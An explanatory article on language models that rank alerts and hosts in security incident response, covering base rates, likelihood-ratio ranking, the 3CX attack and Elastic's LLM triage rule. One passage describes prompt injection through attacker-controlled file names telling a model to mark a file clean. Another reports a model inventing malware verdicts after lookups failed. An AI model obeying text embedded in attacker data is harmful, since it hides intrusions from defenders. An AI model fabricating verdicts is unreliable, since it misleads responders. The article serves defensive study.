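# Language models that rank hosts and alerts in security incident response, and the risks of leaving the ranking unreviewed

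## Alerts, hosts and triage during a security incident

In computer security, triage is the first decision about whether to examine an alert or a machine now, later or not at all. Organisations need it because their monitoring software produces far more alerts than their staff can read, and because an intruder who gets into one machine may move on to others. Large language models, the AI systems behind modern chatbots, now make part of this decision. They mark alerts as attack or benign, and during an intrusion they rank the organisation's hosts (its computers, including laptops, servers and cloud machines) by how likely each is to be affected. A good ranking saves a great deal of work, but if a compromised host is ranked near the bottom and nobody reviews the hosts there, the intruder can keep access to it.

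### From detection rule to decision

A detection rule describes activity that may be an attack, such as a word processor starting a command-line program. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on each host records processes, files and connections and checks them against these rules. Other sensors do the same for network traffic. A match produces an alert, which goes to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores logs and alerts from the whole organisation in one searchable place.

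The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches the SIEM. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how SOC analysts usually work in three tiers. Tier 1, often junior analysts, does the initial review, tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for threats.

A tier-1 analyst can escalate an alert to tier 2 or dismiss it as benign, which closes it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review. A needless escalation wastes some of a tier-2 analyst's time, but that analyst will probably notice the mistake, whereas a wrong dismissal may go unnoticed.

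Most dismissals are correct, but "false positive" describes them poorly. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 SOC practitioners, who distinguished false alarms, where no security-related event took place, from benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched activity that the organisation had a legitimate reason for. The 99% in the title reflects practitioners' perceptions and was not measured, although later papers cite it as an empirical rate. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system built from several language-model agents, with four labels for alerts that need no action: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, bad data, and "undetermined", meaning too little evidence. The system therefore groups alerts that nobody could explain with alerts that somebody did explain.

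*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, compares four years of network alerts, about 115.6 million, from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois with the centre's own forensic reports. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, failed attack attempts at least 27%, and successful attacks about 0.01%. If all nine members of the SOC had done nothing but review alerts for eight hours, they would have had about eleven seconds per alert even on the 24,000-alert day. From 2020, a router handled some of the alerts by automatically blocking the offending addresses. The data cover only network alerts from one research institution with an unusually open network, so the percentages may not hold for EDR alerts elsewhere.

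Teams can also ignore alerts that are escalated to them. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, in which a newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware. The company's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where the team ignored it.

### After a confirmed breach

Responders first determine whether an alert is real. Once they have confirmed an intrusion, they need to know which other hosts the intruder has reached.

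For example, in November 2021 an attacker connected to a server at the same supercomputing centre through a misconfigured Postgres database at 03:42, and downloaded three files to it two minutes later. The attacker then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines and attempt 1,069 web log-ins. The timeline that Yang and colleagues reconstructed contains about 1,100 alerts. All but about thirty concern the log-in attempts, and none concerns the database connection or the download. The attacker also scanned 35 internal hosts. After analysts had cut off the server, they would have learned little from reading its remaining alerts one by one. They needed to know whether any of those 35 hosts, or a host that nobody had listed, had also been compromised. The centre's analysts detected about two thirds of successful attacks on the same day but needed 53 days on average to investigate them.

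The *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), set out a procedure for this stage for American federal agencies. Responders should identify any other systems, devices and accounts the intruder may have touched, and revise the list as evidence comes in. If they find new signs of compromise during containment, they should return to the analysis and redraw the scope. Evidence linking one host to another includes files with the same hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents), programs with the same parent process (the program that started them) and the same user account appearing on both hosts.

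Evidence found during an incident can change how responders should interpret earlier alerts. One of CISA's examples of authorised activity that can look like an incident is a system administrator using remote-control tools to install updates. An analyst who dismissed such an alert last week was probably right to do so. But if responders now discover that the intruder controls the administrator's account, the same alert may identify the first host compromised.

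Overlooking a host can also undo the work on the others. CISA warns that some adversaries watch the defenders and change their methods, so a partial clean-up may tip off an intruder who still has a foothold elsewhere. The current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), advises responders to look for signs of the incident on other potential targets as well as the known ones. A superficial check may let the incident continue unnoticed on those other targets indefinitely.

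### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 100 of them (1%) are real attacks. A classifier (any program that sorts items into categories) catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the benign alerts.

| | Flagged | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign alerts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

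- Recall is the share of real attacks that the classifier flags: 95 of 100, or 95%.
- The false-negative rate is the share it misses: 5 of 100, or 5%. It always equals one minus recall.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real attacks: 95 of 590, or 16%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. Here it is about 0.28.

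Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here because a program that dismissed every alert would score 99%, while the classifier scores 95%.

The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of alerts that are real. Axelsson showed formally more than two decades ago that when intrusions are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces alerts that are overwhelmingly false. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) treats the later research on alert overload as a response to that result. At the supercomputing centre's rate of one real alert in 10,000, the classifier in the example would produce about 530 flags for each real one. Better rules help, but they can't remove the effect. Some teams go further and narrow the rule itself so that the alert never fires again, which permanently dismisses cases that haven't happened yet.

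The five missed attacks are among 9,410 dismissed alerts, so a supervisor who re-examines 100 of those alerts at random has only about a 5% chance of finding even one missed attack. If a check of that size finds none, that is very weak evidence that a classifier misses nothing.

The harm from five missed alerts depends on which alerts they are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, puts the usual tolerance in production at a false-negative rate below 2%. The reason given is that a missed threat can do unbounded damage, while a false flag takes up only analyst time. But all these rates count alerts rather than attacks, and one attack can produce a thousand alerts. In the Postgres case, a classifier that flagged only the log-in attempts would have had a recall of 97%.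 If it had instead flagged just one of the other thirty alerts, its recall would have been near zero, yet an analyst who followed up that alert would have found the same server. The rates also leave out attacks that trigger no alert. At the supercomputing centre, network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the study period.

### Why a ranking acts as a filter

Analysts' time is limited during an incident, so the order of alerts and hosts affects which ones they examine. NIST says organisations should not handle incidents first come, first served. It recommends setting priorities by factors such as how critical the affected system is and how far the attack has progressed, and using software to reduce large sets of events to a number that people can view. The case for ranking is therefore strong, and some kind of ranking is unavoidable. A ranking, unlike a classifier,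 discards nothing, but if a team can examine only 200 items before the next batch arrives, nobody will look at item 201, just as if it had been marked benign.

Ndichu and colleagues include this in their formal description of the task. Alongside the usual error rates they define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which no analyst renders any decision. They then state what a ranking should achieve: assign each alert a number so as to maximise the expected threat coverage within the analysts' time budget. If every investigation takes equally long and there is time for *k* of them, the aim reduces to

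$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k \text{ under } r} y_i\Big]$$

where *r* is the ranking and *y* is 1 for a real attack and 0 for a benign alert. In words: get as many real attacks as possible above the cut-off.

Recall and precision are the same whatever order the flagged alerts are in, but the order affects how many attacks the analysts find. If they have time to review only 200 of the 590 flagged alerts, they find all 95 real attacks when those are at the top of the list. If the list is in random order, they can expect to find about 32. Counting the five attacks that the classifier missed, the effective false-negative rate is then 68%.

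Normalised discounted cumulative gain and mean reciprocal rank both measure how well a system orders alerts. The first gives each real attack credit that shrinks the further down the list it appears, and compares the total with that of a perfect ordering. The second divides one by the position of the first real attack and averages the result over many lists. Ndichu and colleagues recommend both, calculated over only as many top-ranked alerts as analysts can handle in a day. Yet they found that most of the prioritisation studies they surveyed report classification scores instead, because no public dataset they catalogued fully supports a test of prioritisation with real analysts' decisions, records of the investigations and a long enough time span. These studies therefore often show how well a system tells attacks from benign activity, but not how many attacks a busy team would have reached.

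Human review is the usual answer to such worries. In a small survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 practitioners agreed that a person must take part in detecting and first analysing possible attacks. But reviewers are known to be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Ndichu and colleagues note that people may respond to systems that give no reasons with either automation bias or too little trust. Target's security staff seem to have leaned towards too little trust, since they had disabled the detection tool's ability to delete malicious files by itself. A ranked list makes over-trust easy, because an analyst who works from the top and keeps finding real attacks may come to trust the whole list without any evidence about the lower-ranked items.

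### Methods before language models

The simplest way to order alerts is by the severity the detection tool assigns, but severity alone doesn't reflect whether the host is a test machine or the payroll server. Later systems added up several signals, such as the importance of the host, its known vulnerabilities, unusual account behaviour and matches with known attackers' tools. Other systems analysed alerts together, since each step of an attack may look unremarkable by itself. HOLMES related alerts to the stages of an attack. DeepCASE (2022) used a neural network to summarise the events before each alert and grouped alerts with similar histories, so that an analyst could label a whole group at once. Ndichu and colleagues list a workload reduction of about 90% for DeepCASE on real enterprise and synthetic data. They also note that it has a cold-start problem in new environments and that an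 attacker could in theory mislead it by injecting events.

A third approach built provenance graphs, which record which process started which program, opened which file or made which connection. NoDoze (2019) scored each alert by how rare its chain of causes was in the organisation's history, ranking alerts with rarer chains higher. RapSheet built similar graphs from EDR alerts. Rarity is a useful clue, but *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) argues that rankings based on it cope badly with "living off the land", where attackers use a system's own legitimate commands and so look statistically ordinary. None of the 30 alert correlation studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues reported results from production use. Tsegai and colleagues point out that all these systems are limited by following a fixed procedure. When the evidence is insufficient, they do not select what to look up next, whereas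 a language model with access to the SIEM can run another search.

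## Ranking hosts by shared files, parent processes and accounts

Once responders have confirmed that an intruder controls one host, they can search the EDR records of every other host for the traces the intruder left on the first. A detection rule published by Elastic (2025), which sells SIEM and EDR software, shows what they can compare. *Multiple Elastic Defend Alerts from a Single Process Tree* gathers, for each host, the hashes of the files and programs behind its alerts, the parent processes, the user names, the internet domains that programs looked up, and the command lines (the exact text of each command with its options). Most rankings of hosts rely on the hashes, the parent processes and the accounts.

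### File hashes

EDR software computes a file's hash, usually SHA-256, when the file is run or written to disk. In practice, two different files never have the same SHA-256 hash. If an intruder copies a malicious program to five hosts under five names, all five copies have the same hash, and a single search finds them. If no other host in the organisation has the file, the shared hash is about the strongest link between hosts that EDR records can provide.

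The absence of a matching file hash is much weaker evidence than a match. Changing one byte of a file changes its hash completely, and an intruder can easily do this without affecting what the program does. An intruder who prepares a different copy for each host leaves no matching hashes.

Looser fingerprints, such as the imphash, can survive small changes to a program. The imphash depends only on the list of outside functions a program calls, so slightly different builds of the same malware usually share it, but so do many unrelated programs. In the malware database MalwareBazaar (2021), a sample labelled ZLoader has the same imphash as 89 samples of LummaStealer, 85 of RedLineStealer and 62 of Rhadamanthys, three other malware families. Responders who link two hosts because of a shared imphash may be connecting unrelated infections.

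An exact match can be harmless too. Intruders often use the same remote-control and administration tools as the IT department, and every copy of a given version has the same hash. In an undated forum thread, *Screenconnect installer flagged by SentinelOne*, a user of the remote-support program ScreenConnect complained that security software had labelled it as malware on more than 20 machines. If an intruder had used the program on one of those machines, all the others would match, almost all of them because the IT department had installed it.

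### Parent processes

Parent processes can link hosts because intruders who find a way to run commands on one host tend to reuse it on the next. If a database server started a command shell on the compromised host, a database server starting a command shell on another host deserves attention, even if the files that appear afterward have new hashes.

But the recorded parent can be false. On Windows, a program that starts another can name a different running program as the parent. Malicious code in a Word document can use this to start a program that appears to come from the Windows desktop. Elastic's EDR software records the true parent whenever it differs from the declared one, and the company's rule *Parent Process PID Spoofing* (2021, last updated in September 2026) relies on that record. The rule first looks for the start of a program that attackers often misuse, such as Word, the PowerShell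 command-line tool or an unsigned program in a user's own folder. It then looks for a second program that starts within three minutes on the same host and under the same account, and whose true parent is the first program but whose declared parent is a different one.

Even then, the mismatch may be innocent. Installers, updaters, remote-support tools and security products start programs on behalf of other programs, and the rule already contains an exception for Microsoft's Edge browser. Elastic tells analysts to treat such products as "candidate explanations, not benign categories". It tells them to close the alert only if both programs, the declared parent, the signer, the command line, the account and the host all fit one known use of one known product. If the record of the true parent is missing or points to several programs, they should treat the alert as unresolved, not benign.

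An accurate record can also be useless for ranking. Most organisations use management software to install updates, so the same parent process appears on every host they own. That software can also look suspicious. In *Has something changed with the Desktop Central Agent Service regarding patch mgmt*, an undated forum post, an administrator lists several components of an ordinary update tool that an EDR product had reported for their behaviour. If an intruder takes over the management server, the malicious programs it sends out will have the same parent process as legitimate updates.

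### Accounts

Intruders steal passwords on one host and use them to log in to others, so responders also look for the same person's or service's account on more than one host. A personal account that normally appears on one laptop is a useful lead when it shows up on a payroll server. In its guide to the spoofing rule, Elastic recommends looking for other alerts from the same user over the previous 48 hours, then checking alerts from the same host if the user's alerts are few or ambiguous.

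Some accounts appear on nearly every host. A backup program may log in to every server each night with the same service account. Many of Windows' own services run under a built-in account called LocalSystem, so finding it on two hosts shows only that both run Windows.

Other overlaps are hard to see because one person can have several account names. Jane Smith might be "jsmith" on a laptop, "jane.smith" in the company's cloud services and "adm-js" for administrative work. A search for "jsmith" misses the other two, while a search broad enough to find all three may also return John Smith's accounts. Even a correct match shows only that somebody used the account, because the login record looks much the same whether Jane Smith or an intruder typed the password.

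### An example with four hosts

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such clues. It starts from the odds that a host is compromised before anyone looks at the clues, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the clue is on compromised hosts than on clean ones. For two clues,

$$\frac{P(C \mid e_1, e_2)}{P(\bar{C} \mid e_1, e_2)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\bar{C})} \times \frac{P(e_1 \mid C)}{P(e_1 \mid \bar{C})} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid C)}{P(e_2 \mid \bar{C})}$$

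where *C* means that the host is compromised, *C* with a bar that it is clean, and *e* stands for a clue. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose responders know one host is compromised. On it they found a rare program with an unusual parent process, running under an employee's personal account, as well as a common administration tool and a shared service account. Before looking at the other hosts, they put the odds that each is compromised at 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. They then give each kind of match a likelihood ratio, using values invented for this example. A match on the rare program's hash gets 200, as it would if the file were on 40% of compromised hosts and 0.2% of clean ones. The same unusual parent gets 10, and the same personal account gets 5. The common tool's hash gets only 1.2 and the service account 1.1, because both appear nearly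 as often on clean hosts as on compromised ones.

| Host | What it shares with the compromised host | Combined ratio | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare hash (200), unusual parent (10) | 2,000 | 95% |
| 2 | Unusual parent (10), personal account (5) | 50 | 34% |
| 3 | Common tool's hash (1.2), service account (1.1) | 1.32 | 1.3% |
| 4 | Personal account (5); no EDR records | 5 | 4.8% |

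The odds for Host 1 become 2,000 to 99, a probability of about 95% (2,000/2,099). Host 3 matches on as many clues as Host 1, but those matches barely raise its probability above the initial 1%. A program that ranked hosts by the number of matches would rank them equally.

The order is more dependable than the percentages. If the starting odds were 1 to 999, Host 1 would fall to 67% and Host 2 to 4.8%, but the four hosts would stay in the same order because the same starting odds apply to each. A rough guess at those odds is therefore enough for a responder who uses the list only to decide where to look first. If the responder wants to ignore every host below 5%, the guess may determine which hosts are ignored.

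Host 4 comes third. The responders know from a login server that the employee's account was used on host 4, but the host has no EDR software, so a search for the rare file and the unusual parent process returns nothing. Suppose the person or program ranking the hosts takes this empty result as a sign that the host is clean and gives it a ratio of 0.2. That ratio would be fair if the host had working EDR software that detects four intrusions in five, because the search would then come back empty on 20% of compromised hosts and on nearly all clean ones. Without the software, the search comes back empty whether or not the host is compromised, so the correct ratio is 1.

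The mistake multiplies Host 4's combined ratio of 5 by 0.2, which brings its probability back to 1%. Host 4 now ranks below Host 3, so an analyst with time for three hosts will examine Hosts 1, 2 and 3. Host 4 is probably clean, but among 100 hosts like it, about five would be compromised, and the same mistake would rank all 100 below hosts whose only evidence is a common tool and a backup account. Later EDR evidence won't correct the error, because these hosts never produce any. A language model can make the same mistake, so researchers have tested how models treat searches that return nothing.

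Missing records can also suggest that a host is compromised. If a host's EDR software stopped reporting yesterday, an intruder may have switched it off, and the ratio should be above 1. A ranking program therefore needs data showing whether a search ran and found nothing, whether it could not have found anything, or whether the records stopped, because the results table can be empty in all three cases.

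### Clues that come together

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that having one clue doesn't make another more likely among compromised hosts or among clean ones. Clues from the same host often aren't independent. Among hosts that have the first clue, the correct ratio for the second compares how often it appears on compromised hosts with how often it appears on clean ones.

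The rare file on Host 1 may come packaged with the program that launches it, so that every host with the file also has the unusual parent. In that case, the parent adds no information once the responders have seen the hash. Its ratio is 1 instead of 10, and the probability for Host 1 falls from 95% to 67%. For Host 2, the employee may be a developer who starts programs in an odd way on every machine. If the parent's ratio among hosts with that account is only 2, the probability falls from 34% to about 9%.

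Alerts are especially prone to this, because one action can set off several rules. Suppose a backup script on a clean host triggers three alerts, each with a ratio of 5. Multiplying the ratios gives 125 and a probability of 56%, which puts the host above Host 2. If the second and third alerts always follow from the first, the combined ratio is still 5 and the probability is 4.8%.

Elastic's process-tree rule groups alerts from processes that share an ancestor. It raises a new alert if the group contains at least three different processes and at least two different rules or types of detection, so repeated alerts from one detection in a single process don't trigger it. Elastic recommends using the rule to prioritise hosts that are more likely to be compromised. This is reasonable, but Elastic's guide also lists security tools and automated scripts as harmless causes. For example, a single script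 can trigger the rule by starting three processes that match two other rules. Elastic produced the guide with generative AI, and states in a disclaimer that it reviewed the content and that users should validate it.

A careful ranking would give the whole group one ratio, based on how often such groups turn out to be attacks. Few organisations have examined enough compromised hosts to know that figure. They are more likely to have a decent estimate of how often something appears on clean hosts, since they have thousands of those. A very high combined score is therefore often a good reason to investigate a host first, but a poor guide to how sure anyone should be that it is compromised.

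### What a language model adds

Much of this work needs no language model. A database query can find identical hashes, and a short program can multiply ratios. An analyst at the security company G DATA (2026) tested AI tools for malware analysis and found that GPT 5.1-mini, a small and since superseded model, could do simple triage, but that a small script would have done the same job.

A model is more useful when the evidence is text that doesn't match exactly. Two command lines may download a script from different addresses, save it under different names and run it in a hidden window. An exact comparison would not match them, but a model can recognise the same procedure. It can also identify when a long command creates a new administrator account. It can propose that the accounts "jsmith" and "adm-js" belong to the same person, and use job titles or departments in the directory to distinguish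 Jane Smith from John Smith. Elastic now has rules that ask a model to make this kind of judgement about a host, a user or a set of similar identities.

The model can also explain its ranking, so a reviewer can check the reasons behind it. For Host 4, "Same personal account, no EDR records available" gives an analyst far more information than a score of 4.8. But the explanation is useful only if its statements come from the records, and a fluent explanation can present three alerts from one script as three separate pieces of evidence.

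Giving a model text that intruders have written creates a further risk. Security Arsenal's *LLM-Assisted Malware Hash Triage with Gemma and Ollama* (2026), a security vendor's guide, warns that a file name could contain an instruction to mark the file as clean. It describes this risk as real but unlikely, and recommends giving the model selected fields instead of raw reports. That is easier with detection counts and dates than with command lines, which the model has to read even though the intruder wrote them.

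### Invented verdicts on hashes

A model might infer from a program's command line that the program steals passwords, but it cannot infer this from the 64 characters of the file's hash, which contain no readable information about the file. It may have memorised a few well-known hashes from its training text. It has to look up any others in a database such as VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines.

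Security Arsenal's guide makes this point and warns that a model may invent a verdict. The guide draws on an experiment published two days earlier in the diary of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer service that tracks attacks. Bruneau (2026, *Using Gemma4 with Ollama*) ran a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model on a local computer and asked it about files that attackers had downloaded to a honeypot, a decoy machine that records attacks. The model received the ten most frequent file hashes and the text returned by VirusTotal and a second lookup site, CyberGordon. One task was to name the malware family of the top three files.

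Both lookups had failed. According to the model's output, VirusTotal had returned only a request to enable JavaScript, and CyberGordon had returned only generic advice about browsers. The output stated that the model had no threat intelligence about the files, but the model still classified the first as botnet or loader malware, the second as a backdoor or keylogger, and the third as a credential stealer or dropper. It based these labels on how often attackers had downloaded the files, which does not show what type of malware a file is.

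At least the first file seems to be malicious. OffSeq's *Malicious SHA-256 file hash 197c74408e15…* (2026) reports that another company's honeypots recorded it twice in attackers' activity between 28 June and 6 July. So "attackers use this file" would have been a correct answer, and the model's error was in the detail it added. A responder who believed that detail might look for signs of a botnet and overlook something else.

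The model also failed to account for the setting, a honeypot, where attackers are expected to download files. It took the repeated downloads as confirmation of "successful compromise and established persistence", and recommended isolating the host and treating every machine connected through the sensor as compromised. In a ranking of hosts, this mistake would have put machines at the top for no good reason. The same answer warned against assuming a file is safe because it has no result, which is the mistake that ranks Host 4 too low, but it drew a different unfounded conclusion from the missing data.

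Bruneau called the output a nice summary, as long as the model gets the right tools for gathering information. The diary shows no successful lookup on either of the two sites, so there was nothing to check the model's assessments against, although Security Arsenal says the analyst did check them there and praises this as a validation loop. The vendor's main recommendation still makes sense: an ordinary program should look up each hash first, and the model should summarise the results without identifying any file itself. The program should also report a failed lookup as a failure, or the model may again receive a web page's error message instead of evidence.

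A successful lookup may also be inconclusive, because analysis services can disagree about the same file. A MalwareBazaar entry from July and August 2026 describes a file labeled Vidar, a program that steals passwords. One analysis service rated the file clean, another rated it adware, and a third rated it malicious with 100% confidence, while 25 of 36 antivirus engines detected it. A model that received only the clean rating could accurately report that a lookup had found the file clean.

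### The 3CX attack of 2023

3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet. It has more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In March 2023 attackers with links to North Korea hid malware in updates to its desktop app. This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers break into a supplier to reach its customers. People did most of the triage, judging the same kinds of evidence that language models now receive.

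The intrusion began outside the company's network. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, which reports the findings of the incident-response firm Mandiant, traces it to an employee who installed a trading program called X_TRADER on a personal computer in 2022. The installer contained malware, although it came from the maker's own website and carried the maker's valid digital signature, which is meant to show who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. Mandiant believes that the attackers stole the employee's work password from this computer. Two days after infecting it, they used the account to enter 3CX's network through the VPN, the company's connection for remote workers. This is the earliest trace of them that Mandiant found there. A ranking of 3CX's hosts at that moment would have had to rely on the activity of a legitimate account. The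 most important computer was the employee's own, and company EDR software seldom covers personal machines, so its position was much like Host 4's.

Inside the network, the attackers moved between hosts with Fast Reverse Proxy, a tool that anyone can download. They named it MsMpEng.exe, after Microsoft's antivirus program, and put it in the Windows system folder. The tool and the name are each weak evidence, since some administrators use the tool and nearly every Windows host has a program with that name. The combination is close to proof of an attack, because an administrator has no honest reason to disguise a proxy as antivirus software. Multiplying the two weak likelihood ratios, as if the clues were independent, would have badly understated the evidence. A language model might well have flagged the mismatch if its training covered what MsMpEng.exe should be and where Windows normally keeps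 it.

The attackers eventually reached the servers where 3CX built its Windows and Mac apps. On the Windows server, their malware loaded through IKEEXT, a standard Windows service, and ran with LocalSystem privileges. A search for unusual parent processes or accounts would have found little.

The customers had even less reason to suspect the app. They had chosen it themselves, used it on many hosts and expected updates. Its new hash was not suspicious, because every update has a new hash. CrowdStrike (2023), the security company whose report made the attack widely known on 29 March, said the malicious activity came from "a legitimate, signed binary". The app's behaviour revealed the problem. SentinelOne (2023) reports that detections by its EDR software began to spike on 22 March, a week before CrowdStrike's report, and that the software stopped the installers from running and quarantined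 them.

On the same day, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was seeing such alerts. TechTarget reports that forum moderators appeared to treat the problem as SentinelOne's error and sent customers to that company. According to the security company ReversingLabs, many organisations and service providers decided the alerts were false and added the app to their lists of permitted programs. The security software would then let the app run even on hosts where it would otherwise have stopped it.

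In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, explained that the company didn't take the warning about its app very seriously because security products flagged internet-telephone apps quite often. The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, where no antivirus engine found anything, and did not investigate further. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes Galea as saying that a second check a few days later gave the same result.

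Galea had some reason for doubt, since most earlier alerts about such apps had presumably been false, and any guide would recommend looking up the file. But a clean result is weak evidence that a signed program only days old is safe, because antivirus companies may not have analysed it yet. The second check added little because it tested the same file with largely the same engines. SentinelOne had observed what the program did when it ran, which this kind of lookup may never show. A language model with access to VirusTotal would have received the same reassuring result, and would also have had information from its training that 3CX is a well-known company.

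The customers also had a practical reason to want the alerts to be false. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) quotes one who complained that the company's security software had "demolished my call center" by blocking the app, which left the center without calls for a day. Palo Alto Networks tells the story to advertise its product, but the complaint shows that a correct detection can disrupt a business before anyone knows it is correct.

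CrowdStrike's report listed different hashes for two Windows versions and two Mac versions of the app, so searching for one version's hash would have missed hosts with another version. CrowdStrike suggested a query that searched for the app by name and then counted the hosts for each hash.

Huntress, which monitors computers for other organisations, sent out 2,783 incident reports about matching hashes and saw about 8,000 hosts with 3CX software. It did not isolate the hosts automatically because it feared cutting off customers' phones. A match proved that a host had received the malicious file, but not that the attackers had gone on to use that host. In its first security alert, 3CX said the attackers had chosen who would get the next stage of the malware, and that the files had stayed dormant on the vast majority of systems. MITRE ATT&CK lists later targets in defence and cryptocurrency,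 and CrowdStrike saw attackers typing commands by hand in only a small number of cases. A customer with 500 matching hosts therefore had strong evidence for removing the app from all of them, but could not use the hash to decide which to examine first.

Connections to the attackers' servers could separate the hosts better, and CrowdStrike published 21 domain names to search for. A hurried reader might miss several of them, such as "officeaddons" and "azureonlinestorage", because they imitated Microsoft services. The malware also waited before making contact. Huntress found a delay of seven days, while MITRE ATT&CK describes a random delay of one to four weeks. The malicious updates had first appeared on 22 March, so on 29 March many infected hosts would have had no suspicious connections yet, and an analyst who took that as a sign of safety would have cleared them too early.

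In a statement after the attack, 3CX dated the first reports to 29 March and did not mention the previous week's alerts. It has since opened a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where customers can post warnings from security software and staff forward them to the software's maker. In a later thread, *False positive EDR System Alert*, a customer reported that ESET's security software had flagged the 3CX desktop app. A 3CX employee who had seen no similar reports closed the thread, writing "setting this to a false positive as no updates have been received".

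## Elastic's rules that ask a language model about each host

Elastic publishes its detection rules, so anyone can read how it uses a language model to pick out hosts for attention. Elastic's *LLM-Based Attack Chain Triage by Host* (2026) gathers the recent alerts from each host, asks a model whether together they look like an attack, and raises a new alert if the answer is yes or maybe. The rule dates from February 2026, and Elastic last updated it on 3 November. It runs every 30 minutes and checks alerts from the previous 60 minutes.

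Elastic's *Beyond Behaviors* explains why these rules use a language model. The same command may come from an intruder or from an IT department installing software. Engineers used to handle this by writing exceptions into their rules, and every new administration tool needed another one. A model that already knows the common tools can judge many of these cases without an exception.

### From open alerts to a verdict

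The rule is a database query that includes one question to the model near the end. It starts with open alerts, which nobody has acknowledged or closed, and removes those with a risk score of 21 or below, which Elastic classes as low severity. Each remaining alert must name a host and a program, and must contain some detail for the model to interpret, such as a command line, a file path or a domain name.

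The query then discards alerts from machine learning rules and indicator match rules, both of which Elastic considers noisy. Indicator match rules compare activity with a list of known malicious hashes, addresses and domains. The query also leaves out alerts from retired rules and from rules that build a new alert from earlier ones. The February version still included that last group. Excluding it avoids counting the same evidence twice.

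Next, the query groups the alerts by host and keeps hosts on which at least three different rules fired. A host with 40 alerts from two rules does not qualify. The query passes at most ten hosts to the model.

For each host, the query writes a one-line summary. It contains the host's name, the number of alerts and rules, the minutes between the first and last alert, the highest risk score, the names of the rules and the attack stages they relate to. It then lists command lines, the parent processes' command lines, file paths, program libraries, domain names, user names, and paths in the registry, where Windows stores its settings. The instructions after the summary tell the model to answer TP (true positive) if the alerts form an attack chain, FP (false positive) if they are benign, and SUSPICIOUS if they need investigation, and to add a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a reason of up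 to 50 words. The default model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, though an organisation can substitute another.

According to Elastic's manual page *ES|QL COMPLETION command*, the command sends the model a separate request for every row of data. The model therefore evaluates each host without comparing it to others, and cannot detect that a host shares a rare parent process with one that responders already know to be compromised.

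Finally, the query raises an alert if the model's verdict is TP or SUSPICIOUS and its confidence is above 0.7. All these alerts have critical severity and a risk score of 99, whether the model answered SUSPICIOUS with 0.71 confidence or TP with 0.99. An analyst who sorts the queue by risk score will find them at the top, but has to read the confidence scores to rank them against each other.

### Evidence missing from the summary

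The summary contains no file hashes, and the query discards indicator-match alerts, so the model does not receive known malicious hashes by either route. If responders added the rare program from Host 1 to their list of malicious files and the same file then turned up on another host, the resulting alert would not count towards the three rules, and the summary would not include the match. Leaving hashes out does give the model one less opportunity to make up a verdict about a file, as the small model did in Bruneau's honeypot experiment. Under Elastic's guide, analysts extract hashes from a flagged host after the verdict and search for them elsewhere.

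The summary also omits the order of events. The model is instructed to look for reconnaissance followed by exploitation, but the only timing information it gets is the length of the whole period. The summary lists command lines and the parents' command lines separately, without showing which parent started which program. A model can often infer the order, since a file has to arrive before it can run. It will have more trouble if an administrator's network scan and an intruder's commands fall within the same hour.

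For the registry, the query collects the location of a change and the value written there, but it includes only the location in the summary. The location may show that a program will now start whenever the user logs in, and the value would show which program. The simplified query in *Beyond Behaviors* passes both.

### Where a host can drop out

| Step in the query | A host drops out if |
|---|---|
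| Open alerts only | Somebody, or another program, has acknowledged or closed too many of its alerts |
| Alert filters | Its alerts are low-severity, name no program or come from an excluded type of rule |
| One-hour window | Its alerts are too far apart |
| Three different rules | Only one or two rules fired |
| Limit of ten | Ten other hosts take the places |
| Format of the answer | The answer doesn't fit the expected pattern |
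| Verdict | The model answers FP |
| Confidence | The score is 0.7 or lower, even with a verdict of TP |

A host without EDR software, such as Host 4, will usually fail at the alert filters because no alert about it names a program.

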